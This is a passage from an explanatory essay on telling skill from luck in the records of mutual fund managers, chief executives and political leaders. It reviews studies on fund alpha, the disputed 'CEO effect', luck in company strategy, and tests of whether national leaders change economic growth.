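### Zero alpha without zero skill

Even a perfect estimate of alpha might not measure skill. In 2004 the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued that investors move their money to good managers until doing so no longer earns them extra returns. Good ideas only work for a limited amount of money, because a large fund pushes up the price of whatever it buys and must turn to weaker ideas. As a skilled manager's fund grows, its alpha falls until it just covers the fees.

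In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2014) write the alpha on actively invested money as a − bq, where a is the alpha on the first dollar, q is the amount invested and b is how quickly alpha falls as q grows. The manager's annual gain is q(a − bq), which is largest when q = a/(2b). Any money beyond that is better left in an index fund. The table compares two invented managers who both charge 1 per cent and lose 1 percentage point of alpha for every $100 million they actively invest.

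| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha on the first dollar | 4% | 8% |
| Best amount to invest actively | $200 million | $400 million |
| Alpha on that amount | 2% | 4% |
| Annual gain | $4 million | $16 million |
| Fund size once investors stop adding money | $400 million | $1,600 million |
| Alpha of the whole fund before fees | 1% | 1% |
| Alpha after fees | 0% | 0% |

Manager B earns twice the excess return on the first dollar invested and takes four times as much money from the market, but the two funds have identical returns. A researcher comparing their alphas would conclude that the managers are equally skilled.

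Some of Barras and colleagues' results fit this account. Among the funds that attracted the most new money, they classed 18 per cent as skilled over the five years up to the inflow, but only 2.4 per cent over the next five. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the fall, because investors chase good records and some of those records were due to luck.

Fama and French reject the theory's prediction that investors break even, since the funds in their sample lost money for investors after costs. They also argue that active investors as a group can't beat the market before costs, because active and passive investors together own the whole market. Berk and van Binsbergen reply that active investors include individuals as well as funds, so funds can win at the individuals' expense. Passive investors also have to trade at some point, and can lose to better-informed traders when they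 do.

The size of investors' losses depends partly on the benchmark. Berk and van Binsbergen compare funds with Vanguard index funds, because investors could buy those at the time. The portfolios in Fama and French's equation ignore trading costs, and index funds for small or cheap companies did not exist until the 1990s. Against the Vanguard funds, the average alpha after costs was 0.03 per cent a month, or −0.01 per cent when weighted by fund size, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. With the usual equation, the size-weighted alpha in the same sample was significantly negative. But Fama and French found that index funds as a group trailed their benchmark by only 0.16 per cent a year, so investors could have earned close to the benchmark return.

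### Skill measured in dollars

Berk and van Binsbergen propose measuring skill by the money a fund takes from the market, which is its return above the benchmark, before fees, multiplied by its size. Their example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, he beat the benchmark by 2 per cent a month on about $40 million. In his last five, he beat it by only 0.2 per cent a month, but on a fund that grew to more than $10 billion. His gains rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million, although his falling percentage returns alone would make his early success look like luck.

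Across about 6,000 funds, the average gain was $3.2 million a year in 2000 dollars, with longer-lived funds weighted more heavily. But the median fund lost about $20,000 a month, and only 43 per cent of funds gained anything. The average is positive because the better managers controlled most of the money. About half of the average gain comes from counting cheap diversification as a service to investors, and the other half comes from choosing shares and timing the market.

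A few large, lucky funds could produce a positive average, so lasting differences between funds are better evidence of skill. Berk and van Binsbergen ranked funds by how reliably they had made money in the past. The top tenth later gained around $2 million a month, and beat the bottom tenth more often than chance would predict over most periods of three to ten years. The result held when they left out the value of diversification. A fund's current fee income predicted its later gains even better than its past gains did, which suggests that investors can recognise skilled managers. These findings are hard to explain if fund managers have no skill, but they do not mean that an investor can profit by hiring a skilled one.

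### Newer evidence

Oh and Patton (2026), in *Skill and Efficiency in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, a Federal Reserve working paper, split a fund's alpha into "efficiency", its ability to collect the rewards for the risks it takes, and "skill", which is the rest. The usual equation assumes that any fund exposed to the market earns the full reward for that risk, but trading and other costs reduce what funds receive. Between 1999 and 2023, the reward for market risk was 8.8 per cent a year on paper, but the 4,853 funds in their sample earned only 6.9 per cent for it.

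Efficiency lasts longer than what Oh and Patton call skill. A fund whose efficiency is 1 point above average in one period is expected to be 0.13 points above average in the next, compared with 0.05 points for "skill" and 0.10 for alpha as a whole. So in the sense used for golf and poker, much of their "skill" is luck, and efficiency is partly skill. Funds that score highest on one part tend to score low on the other, perhaps because working on one takes attention away from the other. Some of this pattern may come from estimation error, since overestimating one part of a fund's alpha means underestimating the other.

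The share of funds that appear skilled also varies by type of market. *Bond vs. Equity Mutual Fund Performance Using False Discovery Rate (FDR)* (2026) uses a version of Barras and colleagues' method modified to miss fewer skilled funds. With data from 1999 to 2016, it classes 33.9 per cent of bond funds as beating their benchmarks after costs, compared with 1.8 per cent of stock funds. A more detailed model gives 55.7 per cent for corporate bond funds and 23.8 per cent for government bond funds. This fits the idea that research earns the most where information is expensive, though a bond benchmark that leaves out some risks would also make the funds look skilled.

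Stock funds may struggle to beat the market because they have so many capable rivals. *Scale and Skill in Active Management* finds that the fund industry became more skilled over time, but that beating the market became harder for each fund as the industry grew. This resembles the paradox of skill, except that the industry's growth not only makes winners harder to identify but also reduces what a given amount of skill earns.

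A better method can still give some funds an advantage. According to *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, the 10 per cent of funds that used machine learning most in their trading beat the 10 per cent that used it least by 2.4 to 3.0 per cent a year after adjusting for risk. Lower expenses account for part of this gap, and better managers may have been quicker to adopt the technology. If Berk and Green are right, the advantage should shrink as investors move money into these funds, even if the models work as well as before.

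## Business: how much chief executives and strategy explain

An investor can compare a fund manager with an index fund, but there is no such benchmark for a chief executive officer (CEO), because nobody can observe what a company would have earned under someone else. Management researchers therefore compare CEOs with one another and try to control for everything else that affects profits.

### Dividing up a company's profits

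Researchers usually study a company's return on assets, meaning its profit as a percentage of everything it owns, for each of ten or twenty years. *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?* (Quigley, Chirico and Baù, 2022) describes how they predict these returns in four steps. They start with the calendar year, which picks up booms and recessions. Then they add an average for each industry, one for each company, and finally one for each chief executive's years in charge. R squared, the share of variance explained, rises at every step. Researchers credit each rise to the factor just added, and they call the last rise the "CEO effect".

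Suppose a company earns 10 per cent a year under one chief executive and 6 per cent under the next, each serving five years, in an industry that averages 5 per cent. The company's average is 8 per cent, so the analysis attributes the 3 points above the industry to the company, and the 2 points above or below 8 to each executive. The CEO effect therefore measures how much executives differ, not how good they are, and equally brilliant executives, like the golf clones, would produce an effect of zero.

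The estimated CEO effect depends heavily on the order in which industries, companies and executives are added to the analysis. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, analysed about 1,400 American companies and found a CEO effect of 18.0 per cent when they added executives last, but 52.8 per cent when they added them first. Most executives run only one company, so their average results also reflect their company and industry. Adding executives first therefore attributes to them nearly all the variation that the usual order divides between industries (9.3 per cent), companies (25.8) and executives (18.0).

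Neither order is right. Adding executives last gives them no credit when a company does consistently well because its board always hires well, and adding them first gives them credit for inheriting a good company. Executives who move between companies could help separate the two effects. Alison Mackey studied such people in 2008 and found a CEO effect of 29 per cent. But only about 5 to 7 per cent of the executives in her full sample had run more than one company. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) note in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* that she thought the result was probably biased. Companies that hire an experienced chief executive tend to pick someone who made a big difference in the last job.

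Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this line of research in 1972 with 20 years of data from 13 industries. Other researchers left executives out and asked whether profits depend more on the industry or on the company. *If Entry Strategy and Money go Together* (2011) compares several of these studies, including those by Richard Schmalensee (1985) and Richard Rumelt (1991). Anita McGahan and Michael Porter published another such study in 1997. The table gives rounded shares of the variance in profit margins for Lieberson and O'Connor's study and in return on assets for the others. A business unit is one company's operation in one industry.

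| Study | Industry | Company | Business unit | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberson and O'Connor, 1972 | 29% | 23% | – | 15% |
| Schmalensee, 1985 | 20% | not significant | – | – |
| Rumelt, 1991 | 4% | 2% | 44% | – |
| McGahan and Porter, 1997 | 19% | 4% | 32% | – |
| Mackey, 2008 | less than executives | less than executives | – | 29% |
| Quigley and Hambrick, 1950–1969, step by step | 16% | 48% | – | 8% |
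| Quigley and Hambrick, 1990–2009, step by step | 4% | 32% | – | 16% |
| Quigley and Hambrick, 1950–1969, multilevel | 12% | 44% | – | 14% |
| Quigley and Hambrick, 1990–2009, multilevel | 2% | 18% | – | 23% |

Rumelt's industry share is lower than McGahan and Porter's partly because he studied only manufacturing, where industries differ less in profitability than in the rest of the economy. Both studies found that the business unit matters more than the industry or the parent company. But the business-unit share includes anything that lasts through the years studied, such as a patent or a lucky early contract, and Rumelt had only four years of data. The finding is therefore weaker support than people often think for the claim that a good strategy is worth more than a good industry.

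### Did executives become more important?

Quigley and Hambrick studied 1,015 American companies over 60 years. A University of Georgia press release, *Do CEOs deserve all the attention they get?* (2015), puts the CEO effect they found at 6 to 8 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s and about 25 per cent at the time of publication. These widely quoted figures exaggerate the rise, apparently because they come from different methods. For return on assets, the effect rose from 8 to 16 per cent with the step-by-step method and from 14 to 23 per cent with multilevel modelling (explained below). In the release, Quigley also describes the 25 per cent as the executive's share of the company's profit. It is the share of the differences in profit that executives account for, which could be a quarter even if executives added nothing to profits on average.

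Quigley and Hambrick suggest that chief executives now have more options, such as moving work abroad, and face more pressure from shareholders to take risks. In the basic equation, more options would raise b, the return to skill, because the results of good and bad decisions would differ more.

Profits also came to vary much more widely, which the percentages don't show. The typical standard deviation of return on assets within a year rose from 3.7 percentage points in 1950–1969 to 11.6 in 1990–2009. Combined with the multilevel shares, these figures imply that differences between executives had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in the first period and 5.5 in the last. The differences credited to executives therefore roughly quadrupled, while their share of the variance rose by two thirds. Industry's share fell from 12 to 2 per cent, although differences between industries grew slightly,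 from about 1.3 points to 1.6.

Some of what is credited to executives may be luck, though. Companies' results became harder to explain over the same period, and the step-by-step method wrongly attributes more of the results to executives when luck plays a larger part.

### Fitza's random companies

Markus Fitza showed this in 2014 by applying the method to data in which executives could not matter. He kept the real lists of companies, industries and chief executives for 1993 to 2012, but replaced each company's annual return with a random number from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the real returns. He applied the method to 100 data sets made this way.

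The true CEO effect in the random data was zero, but the method produced an average estimate of 13.3 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent for the real data. Fitza subtracted 13.8, the upper end of the range for the random average, from 17.7 and concluded that only 3.9 per cent was clearly distinguishable from chance.

Short tenures cause most of the problem. Luck doesn't average out completely over a few years, so some executives look better than others even when all the results are random. If a company has ten years of random returns, each extra average that researchers fit accounts for about a tenth of the variance. With two executives who serve five years each, researchers fit one average beyond the company's own, which creates a false CEO effect of about 10 per cent. With five executives who serve two years each, they fit four extra averages, and the false effect is about 40 per cent.

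The same arithmetic predicts what Quigley and Graffin found when they repeated Fitza's test with 3,627 executives at 1,399 companies and 20,348 yearly results. Subtracting one executive per company leaves 2,228, so executives should appear to explain 2,228/20,348, or 10.9 per cent, of the variation in purely random data. Quigley and Graffin found 11.0 per cent. They had left out executives who served only one year, and including them raised the figure to about 13 per cent.

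Quigley, Chirico and Baù found a substantially larger CEO effect in private Swedish companies than in listed ones. Shorter tenures in private companies can't explain the gap, because the same check, based on the numbers of executives and companies, gives false effects of about 17 per cent for private companies and 16 for listed ones.

### Quigley and Graffin's reply

Fitza was right that noise creates false credit for CEOs, but subtracting the full 11 points he found in random data is too much. His data were entirely noise, whereas noise makes up only about 54 per cent of the variance in Quigley and Graffin's real data, so it can create only about 54 per cent as much false credit, or 6 points. Subtracting 6 points from their original 18 per cent leaves a CEO effect of about 12 per cent. Quigley and Graffin recommend adjusted R squared, which includes a penalty for every average fitted. It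 gives 13.0 per cent for the real data and zero for the random data.

Quigley and Graffin prefer multilevel modelling. They assume that executives' effects follow a bell curve and estimate how wide the curve is, instead of fitting a separate average to every executive. The estimated CEO effect includes only the differences that remain after allowing for the luck in executives' averages. They found a CEO effect of 21.8 per cent in the real data and 0.1 per cent in the random data.

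The multilevel figure is higher than 12 per cent mainly because the step-by-step method assigns variance to the company before the executive. A company's average includes the average effect of its executives, so with about 2.6 executives per company, the method attributes nearly two fifths of the true variance between executives to the company. Adding this back raises the 12 per cent to about 20.

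### Luck that lasts for years

In *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) responded by using more realistic assumptions about how chance affects companies. He found the CEO effect almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method he used, including multilevel modelling. His original random numbers were independent from one year to the next, but a company's luck often lasts. For example, a rival's scandal may bring in customers who stay for years.

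This problem is larger the longer luck persists. Suppose half of each year's luck carries over to the next. Average luck over a five-year tenure then has about 45 per cent of the variance of a single year's luck, compared with 20 per cent if the years were independent. A model that assumes independence attributes the extra variance to lasting qualities of the executive or the company.

Quigley and Graffin accept that some luck coincides with one person's tenure. Mary Barra, for example, became head of General Motors shortly before a recall over faulty ignition switches that predated her appointment. They argue that such events should cancel out across many executives, because luck can hide a distinctive performance as easily as it can create one. Their argument holds for average performance but not for variance, which luck increases however many executives are studied.

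Short tenures can also hide real differences between chief executives. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* finds that companies run by "leaders", who spend more time in meetings with other senior executives and with people from several departments, tend to be more productive and profitable. The difference appears about three years after a new chief executive arrives, and according to Carrier Management, Fitza puts the average tenure at only four years. But when Quigley and Graffin credited executives with results from one year later, the CEO effect rose only slightly, and with a delay of two or three years it fell substantially.

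Other researchers have reached estimates far above 20 per cent. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) introduced a method called "CEO in Context", which accounts for executives' circumstances in more detail and gives a much larger effect than the usual methods. *The "CEO in context" technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) generally confirmed the high figure with a much larger sample, though a larger sample cannot correct any bias in the method.

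Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023) argue in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time* that these very large effects are spurious. They used a multilevel model in which a company's results in one year can depend on those of the year before, so it can separate lasting luck from the executive's contribution. They still found a CEO effect, and concluded that Fitza had also gone too far in calling it nearly indistinguishable from chance. Because their model directly addresses his main objection, their finding is better evidence than either of the earlier extremes.

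### Predicting results that the model has not seen

All these methods explain past results. In *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether knowing the chief executive helps to predict results not used in training. They trained nearly 100 machine-learning models on 20 years of data, and information about the executive made little difference to the predictions.

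Their data limited how much information about executives could add. The sample had 1,779 executives at 1,245 companies, so at least 700 companies had only one executive, unless many executives ran several companies. For those companies, information about the company already identifies the executive. *Contextualized CEO Effect*, a seminar paper, replies that numerical data miss what matters about executives. Adding written biographies and company descriptions raised R squared on new data by 3.54 percentage points, though some of that gain could come from the company descriptions.

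A test by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler that shuffles leaders' terms of office also found little sign of executive effects.

### Real and fake changes of chief executive

Studying what happens when a company changes its chief executive avoids comparing companies that differ in many other ways. But if researchers call the executive with the higher average result "better", performance will appear to rise whenever a "better" one arrives, even if both are equally able and the difference is due to luck.

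Suppose luck alone causes productivity to vary with a standard deviation of 10 per cent a year, and two equally good executives serve five years each. The difference between their five-year averages has a standard deviation of 6.3 per cent, so the luckier one will look about 5 per cent better on average. A real improvement would have to be distinguished from a gap of that size.

In *CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025), Miklós Koren and colleagues measure this false improvement with a placebo. They used official records of all Hungarian companies and their chief executives from 1992 to 2022. They randomly assigned fake changes of executive to companies whose leadership had not changed, and treated the years before and after each one as if different people had been in charge. Any apparent effect of a fake change must be noise, so subtracting it from the apparent effect of real changes estimates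 the true effect. In the invented example, a 9 per cent rise after real changes and a 5 per cent rise after fake ones would leave an estimated effect of 4 percentage points.

After this correction, a chief executive better than the previous one raised the company's productivity by an average of 3 per cent, and a worse one lowered it by an average of 2 per cent. These average changes can't be compared directly with the shares of variance in the table. A company with low profit margins could still gain a lot from 3 per cent more output with the same staff and equipment.

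Koren and colleagues also estimate that changes of chief executive account for 30 per cent of the growth in the variance of productivity between companies during their first ten years. That growth excludes the differences in productivity the companies started with.

The placebo works best if luck affects results similarly in companies that change executives and companies that do not. Boards often replace an executive during a crisis or after a change of owner, when results are unusually volatile. The fake changes in stable companies would then remove too little noise, and the estimated net effect would be too high. The estimate may also leave out part of what executives do in large listed companies, because the model assigns strategic decisions to the owners and only operational ones to the chief executive. That assumption suits a small family business better than a multinational.

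Studying unplanned absences avoids the problem that boards choose when to act. *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020) found that a chief executive's time in hospital significantly affected profitability and investment, while the hospitalisation of other senior executives had no similar effect. This shows that companies need someone in the job, but not how much one competent executive differs from another, which the CEO effect is meant to measure.

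When a chief executive dies, a successor takes over, so deaths help show how much it matters who holds the job. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found that many deaths caused large moves in the company's share price. Some prices rose, which suggests that investors expected the successor to be better or cheaper, while others fell. The price moves also predicted later changes in operating performance, so investors were not just reacting to the shock of the death.

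Stock returns can understate how much chief executives matter over longer periods. *Do we overestimate the impact of CEOs on company performance?* (Hinks, 2021) reports a study in which chief executives explained only 2 per cent of the variation in stock returns, compared with 11 per cent for global changes. Once investors know that an executive is good, the share price already includes the expected benefit, so later returns will look ordinary unless the executive does better or worse than expected. A skilled fund manager can have an alpha of zero for a similar reason.

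The original step-by-step figures are too high as measures of what executives contribute beyond company averages, in large part because tenures are short. It is still unclear how much of the rest comes from lasting luck. A modest real effect fits the evidence best, since the deaths and the Hungarian placebo test both point to real differences between executives. Even a precise figure would describe only the people boards hire, who usually have long business careers and score well, though not exceptionally, on intelligence tests.

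### Luck that looks like strategy

A good strategy can also be hard to distinguish from luck. In 1986 the management scholar Jay Barney pointed out that companies usually have to buy what their strategies require, such as land, patents or other companies. If several bidders know what a resource is worth, they bid its price up to that value, which leaves no extra profit for the winner. A company can earn extra profit only by knowing something its rivals don't, or by being lucky.

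Suppose a drug patent has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $1 billion and is otherwise worthless. Well-informed bidders will pay up to $100 million. At that price, the buyer gains $900 million if the drug works and loses $100 million if it doesn't, so the average gain is zero. Afterwards, the one buyer in ten who succeeds may look like a brilliant strategist. A more skilled buyer, whose better research correctly shows a 20 per cent chance when everyone else thinks it is 10, would have an expected gain of $100 million but would still lose money four times out of five.

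Barney's argument applies less well to things that companies build for themselves, such as a reputation or a well-run factory. But his point about information still holds, because a company has to decide what to build before it knows what will be profitable.

Jerker Denrell showed in 2004 how luck could produce even a long period of success. In his model, a company's resources follow a random walk. Each year's random gains and losses are added to what the company already has, so luck accumulates instead of averaging out.

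Imagine two identical companies whose relative position changes by the equivalent of a coin toss each month. It is natural to expect the lead to change hands often, with each company ahead about half the time. In fact, long one-sided periods are common. The chance that a given company leads for no more than a fraction x of a long contest is

(2/π) × arcsin(√x)

which gives a 41 per cent chance that one of the two will lead at least 90 per cent of the time. A historian who looked for the reasons behind that company's lasting advantage would be explaining coin tosses. If the contest restarted from the beginning, the other company would be just as likely to lead.

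In 2012 Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed asked how long a company must perform well before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. They ranked American companies by performance in each year from 1965 to 2008 and measured how often a company at each rank moved to every other rank the following year. They then simulated companies that moved between ranks at these rates but had no lasting differences in ability. A real company's record is evidence of more than luck only if few simulated companies do as well over the same number of years.

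A company's chance of a long run at the top through luck depends heavily on how much its rank carries over from one year to the next. If ranks were random every year, a company would have a one in 10 billion chance of finishing in the top tenth for ten years in a row. If a company in the top tenth instead had a 60 per cent chance of staying there the next year, the chance would rise to 0.1 × 0.6⁹, or about one in 1,000. Among 5,000 companies, about five would then manage it without any lasting advantage, and a business book could present them as success stories.

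Henderson and colleagues nevertheless found more companies with long records of success than their simulations produced. The test was demanding because the simulations used real companies' rates of movement up and down the performance rankings. If skill helps companies stay near the top, the simulated "luck" already includes some of its effect. The result is therefore good evidence that some companies have lasting advantages, though these could come from a patent or a protected market as well as from a better strategy.

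## Political leaders: testing whether who governs changes results

Sudden deaths helped to show how much chief executives matter, and economists have used them to study national leaders too. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) compared countries' economic growth before and after a leader died in office. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash is unrelated to the economy. Comparing growth under different leaders would otherwise be misleading, because growth affects who stays in power. For example, American presidents win re-election more often in booms, and fast-growing countries have fewer coups.

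Across 130 countries, 105 leaders died in office between 1945 and 2000. Jones and Olken left out 28 assassinations, which economic trouble may have provoked, and 20 deaths with too little usable data from the surrounding years. For each of the remaining 57, they compared average growth in the five years before and after the death, excluding the year of the death.

Growth would differ between the two periods even if leaders made no difference, so they asked whether it differed by more than usual. If luck makes a country's growth vary with a standard deviation of σ a year, the change between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. Replacing one leader with another of unrelated quality adds 2θ², where θ is the extra growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better. The actual variance divided by the variance from luck alone is then

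J = 1 + 5θ²/σ²

Across the 57 deaths, J was 1.31 and the standard deviation of growth in these countries was about 6 percentage points, which makes θ about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

China, for example, grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent a year after his death. But the average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero, because growth fell after some deaths and rose after others. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found no unusual change in growth.

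The effect came from autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points. It was especially strong where the autocrat faced no political parties or legislature. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth.

A sudden death might also disrupt the economy no matter who takes over, which could make leaders look more important than they are. But the results mostly held when Jones and Olken excluded another one or two years after each death, so short-lived disruption probably doesn't explain them.

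### Shuffling the leaders

Only a few leaders die in office. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that uses every leader and works for mayors, executives and coaches as well. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the average result under each leader, and the share of all the variation in results (R squared) that these averages explain.
2. Shuffle the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping every leader's term in one piece and at its real length.
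3. Calculate R squared again, as if the shuffled leaders had really served in those years.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and count how often a shuffled order fits better than the real one.

Suppose leader A governs for two years and leader B for one. There is only one other possible order.

| Year | Growth | Real order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | A | B |
| 2 | 4% | A | A |
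| 3 | 1% | B | A |
| R squared | | 100% | 25% |

The real order fits better because growth changed when the leader did. One country with two leaders can't show that leaders matter, since the real order would fit better half the time by luck. But if leaders do matter, the real order should fit better consistently across many countries. The test depends on terms of different lengths, because if A and B had each served two years, swapping them would leave R squared unchanged.

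Berry and Fowler's data on American mayors show why the shuffling is necessary. Averages for each mayor explained 60.8 per cent of the variation in local employment growth, and still explained 60.6 per cent when the mayors were shuffled into the wrong years. Without the second figure, the first would look like strong evidence that mayors matter.

Some cities grow faster than others for decades, so any way of dividing the years among mayors picks up those differences. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, and a mayor whose term coincides with a run gets the credit. Adjusted R squared, which Quigley and Graffin recommended for studying executives, does not solve the problem. It was still 21 per cent for the shuffled mayors after Berry and Fowler removed each city's average.

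### Presidents, governors, executives and coaches

For world leaders between 1876 and 2010, R squared was 0.275 with the leaders in their real order and averaged 0.244 when their order was shuffled. Only three of 1,000 shuffles fitted better than the real order. Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation in economic growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

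These two figures do not match if the 24 per cent is a share of variance. Growth within countries had a standard deviation of 6.0 points, so a leader effect that explained 24 per cent of the variance would be √0.24 × 6.0, or 2.9 points. Berry and Fowler seem to have taken 24 per cent of the standard deviation instead.

The 24 per cent also looks too high as a share of variance. It comes from simulations in which they added leader effects of known size to random noise and measured the gap between the real and shuffled fits. They say multiplying the leader effects by one-ninth makes leaders explain a tenth of the variation. But if leader effects and noise both start with a standard deviation of 1, leaders then explain only (1/9)² / (1 + (1/9)²), or 1.2 per cent, of the variance.

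On that reading, their 24 per cent corresponds to about 9 per cent of the variance, or 1.8 points of growth. The small gap between 0.275 and 0.244 supports the lower figure. Shuffled terms overlap with real ones, so with terms of about five years they would still capture roughly two thirds of any true leader effect. A true share of 24 per cent should therefore have produced a gap of about 0.08, rather than the observed 0.03. The last column of the table converts their other estimates the same way.

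| Leaders and outcome | R squared, real order | R squared, shuffled | Shuffles that fit better | Berry and Fowler's estimate | Converted to share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders, growth | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.3% | 24% | 9% |
| – always autocracies | 0.176 | 0.149 | 5.3% | 23% | 8% |
| – countries that switched | 0.278 | 0.240 | 0.6% | 26% | 11% |
| – always democracies | 0.389 | 0.391 | 50.6% | 0% | 0% |
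| US governors, income | 0.166 | 0.154 | 23.9% | 16% | 3% |
| US governors, property crime | 0.182 | 0.166 | 3.8% | 18% | 5% |
| US mayors, employment | 0.608 | 0.606 | 42.9% | 7% | under 1% |
| US mayors, property crime | 0.159 | 0.164 | 71.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Chief executives, return on assets | 0.136 | 0.147 | 41.1% | 0% | 0% |
| NFL coaches, wins | 0.350 | 0.318 | 1.5% | 21% | 7% |
| Baseball managers, wins | 0.383 | 0.328 | under 0.1% | 25% | 10% |
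| NHL coaches, wins | 0.432 | 0.372 | 0.4% | 26% | 11% |
| NBA coaches, wins | 0.415 | 0.315 | under 0.1% | at least 30% | at least 16% |

Like Jones and Olken, Berry and Fowler found no effect on growth in democracies. Governors made a detectable difference to state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not to income or employment. Party differences did not explain these effects. For employment, shuffled governors fitted the data better than real ones in 99.8 per cent of shuffles. That would be very unlikely if governors had no effect, so the test may not work properly on those data.

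Mayors had no detectable effect on any of six outcomes, even in cities that give the mayor more independent power. Chief executives had a detectable effect on only one of nine outcomes, the amount of cash their companies held, and nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 37 per cent of the time. The finding on executives fits Fitza's side of the dispute over them better than Quigley and Graffin's. But the test assumes that leaders affect results only while in office, so it could miss some of the effect of executives whose decisions take years to affect results.

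Coaches had the most consistent effects, in every sport tested. One weakness in this evidence is that teams fire coaches who lose. In the NFL, a season one standard deviation better than average cuts the chance that the coach leaves by 13 percentage points, from a base of 24 per cent. Among world leaders, growth one standard deviation better than average cuts it by only 2.4 points, from 19 per cent. When Berry and Fowler simulated leaders who had no effect but could lose their jobs after bad results, the test wrongly found an effect between 3 and 8.5 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5 per cent. Firing therefore can't account for results as strong as those for baseball or basketball.

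### How small an effect the test can find

A failure to find an effect means little if the test would have missed it. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, their test usually missed leader effects of 5 per cent on their scale, reliably found effects of 15 per cent in most settings, and found effects of 25 per cent almost every time. These effects equal about 0.3, 3 and 10 per cent of the variance, so the test is more sensitive than it appears.

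The test was weaker for mayors and for NHL and NBA coaches because there was less data. It was stronger for chief executives than for world leaders. If executives accounted for a tenth of the variance in the outcomes tested, the test should almost certainly have detected their effect.

Like the CEO effect, these tests measure only how much leaders differ, so even a sensitive test can find nothing when leaders are powerful. Berry and Fowler point out that tough elections or careful hiring may let through only good candidates, who then perform about equally well. A test would then find no leader effect, but replacing a leader with a random member of the public could still be a disaster. Jones and Olken similarly note that a test can miss leaders' influence when successors resemble the leaders they replace.

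The absence of an effect in democracies has at least two possible explanations. Courts, legislatures and parties may limit what leaders can do, so a leader's skill would make less difference. Or elections may produce leaders of similar skill. Jones and Olken's results for autocrats favour the first explanation, since autocrats without a legislature mattered more than those with one. But autocrats without a legislature may also have differed more in skill.

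### Which leaders were good

Knowing that leaders differ does not tell anyone which ones were good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to find out, using a method that researchers developed to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They first subtracted the average growth of the country's region in each year. They then estimated each leader's contribution as

ψ × (growth under this leader − γ × growth under the country's other leaders)

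Here γ allows for countries that grow quickly whoever is in charge, and ψ shrinks the result towards zero because much of it is luck. In the simulations, γ averaged 0.57 and ψ averaged 0.28. Suppose a country grows 5 points faster than its region under one leader and 2 points faster under the others. The first leader gets credit for 0.28 × (5 − 0.57 × 2), or about 1.1 points.

Without this shrinkage, judging leaders by their records is less accurate than assuming they are all equally good. In simulations where leaders' true contributions had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, judging each leader by average growth gave a typical error of 3.2 points, while assuming all leaders were equal gave an error of 1.5. The best method reduced the error only slightly, to 1.3.

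Of 646 leaders who served at least three years, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish only 44 from average, 26 of them good and 18 bad. Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, ranked highest, with an estimated 3.25 percentage points of extra growth a year. Deng Xiaoping, often credited with China's boom, was not among the 44. China's growth has varied widely from year to year, and most other Chinese leaders also presided over fast growth. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon were among the 18 bad leaders, partly because the method groups the United States with Europe, which was growing quickly when they were in office.

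Easterly and Pennings disagree with the other two studies about democracies. They estimate that leaders' contributions to growth have a standard deviation of 1.04 points in established democracies and 1.35 elsewhere, a difference that is not statistically significant. The yearly noise in growth is much smaller in democracies, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points instead of 5.0. Leaders would therefore account for about 14 per cent of the variance in democracies and 7 per cent elsewhere, even though their estimated contributions vary less in democracies. In the published version, Easterly and Pennings (2025) still find that leaders outside democracies are not much more likely than democratic leaders to stand out as good or bad.

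Slow changes in growth may explain part of the disagreement. Easterly and Pennings treat each year's luck as independent, so their method attributes growth that stays high or low for years to whoever was in office. Japan's income per head grew by 8.7 per cent a year under Hayato Ikeda in the early 1960s and by 1.1 per cent under Junichiro Koizumi in the 2000s. The method ranks Ikeda among the best leaders and Koizumi among the worst, although a slowdown over several decades may have had little to do with either man. Berry and Fowler's test is less likely to produce this error, because slow trends affect its results for shuffled leaders as much as for real ones. The evidence that leaders affect growth is therefore weaker for democracies than for autocracies.

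The three studies give similar estimates for all countries together. Jones and Olken's 1.5 points imply that leaders account for about 6 per cent of the variance in yearly growth within a country. Easterly and Pennings's pooled estimate of 1.33 points implies 8 per cent, and Berry and Fowler's converted estimate is 9 per cent.

Long service makes it easier to recognise an exceptional leader. Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 versions of the NFL in which every coach was equally good. A coach matched Bill Belichick's record over his first 17 seasons with the New England Patriots in only five of them. But in 62 per cent of the simulations, some coach matched or beat the best first season in the league's history by luck. No real coach's record could be distinguished from luck until the fifth season, and an American president's term lasts only four years.

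### What decides elections

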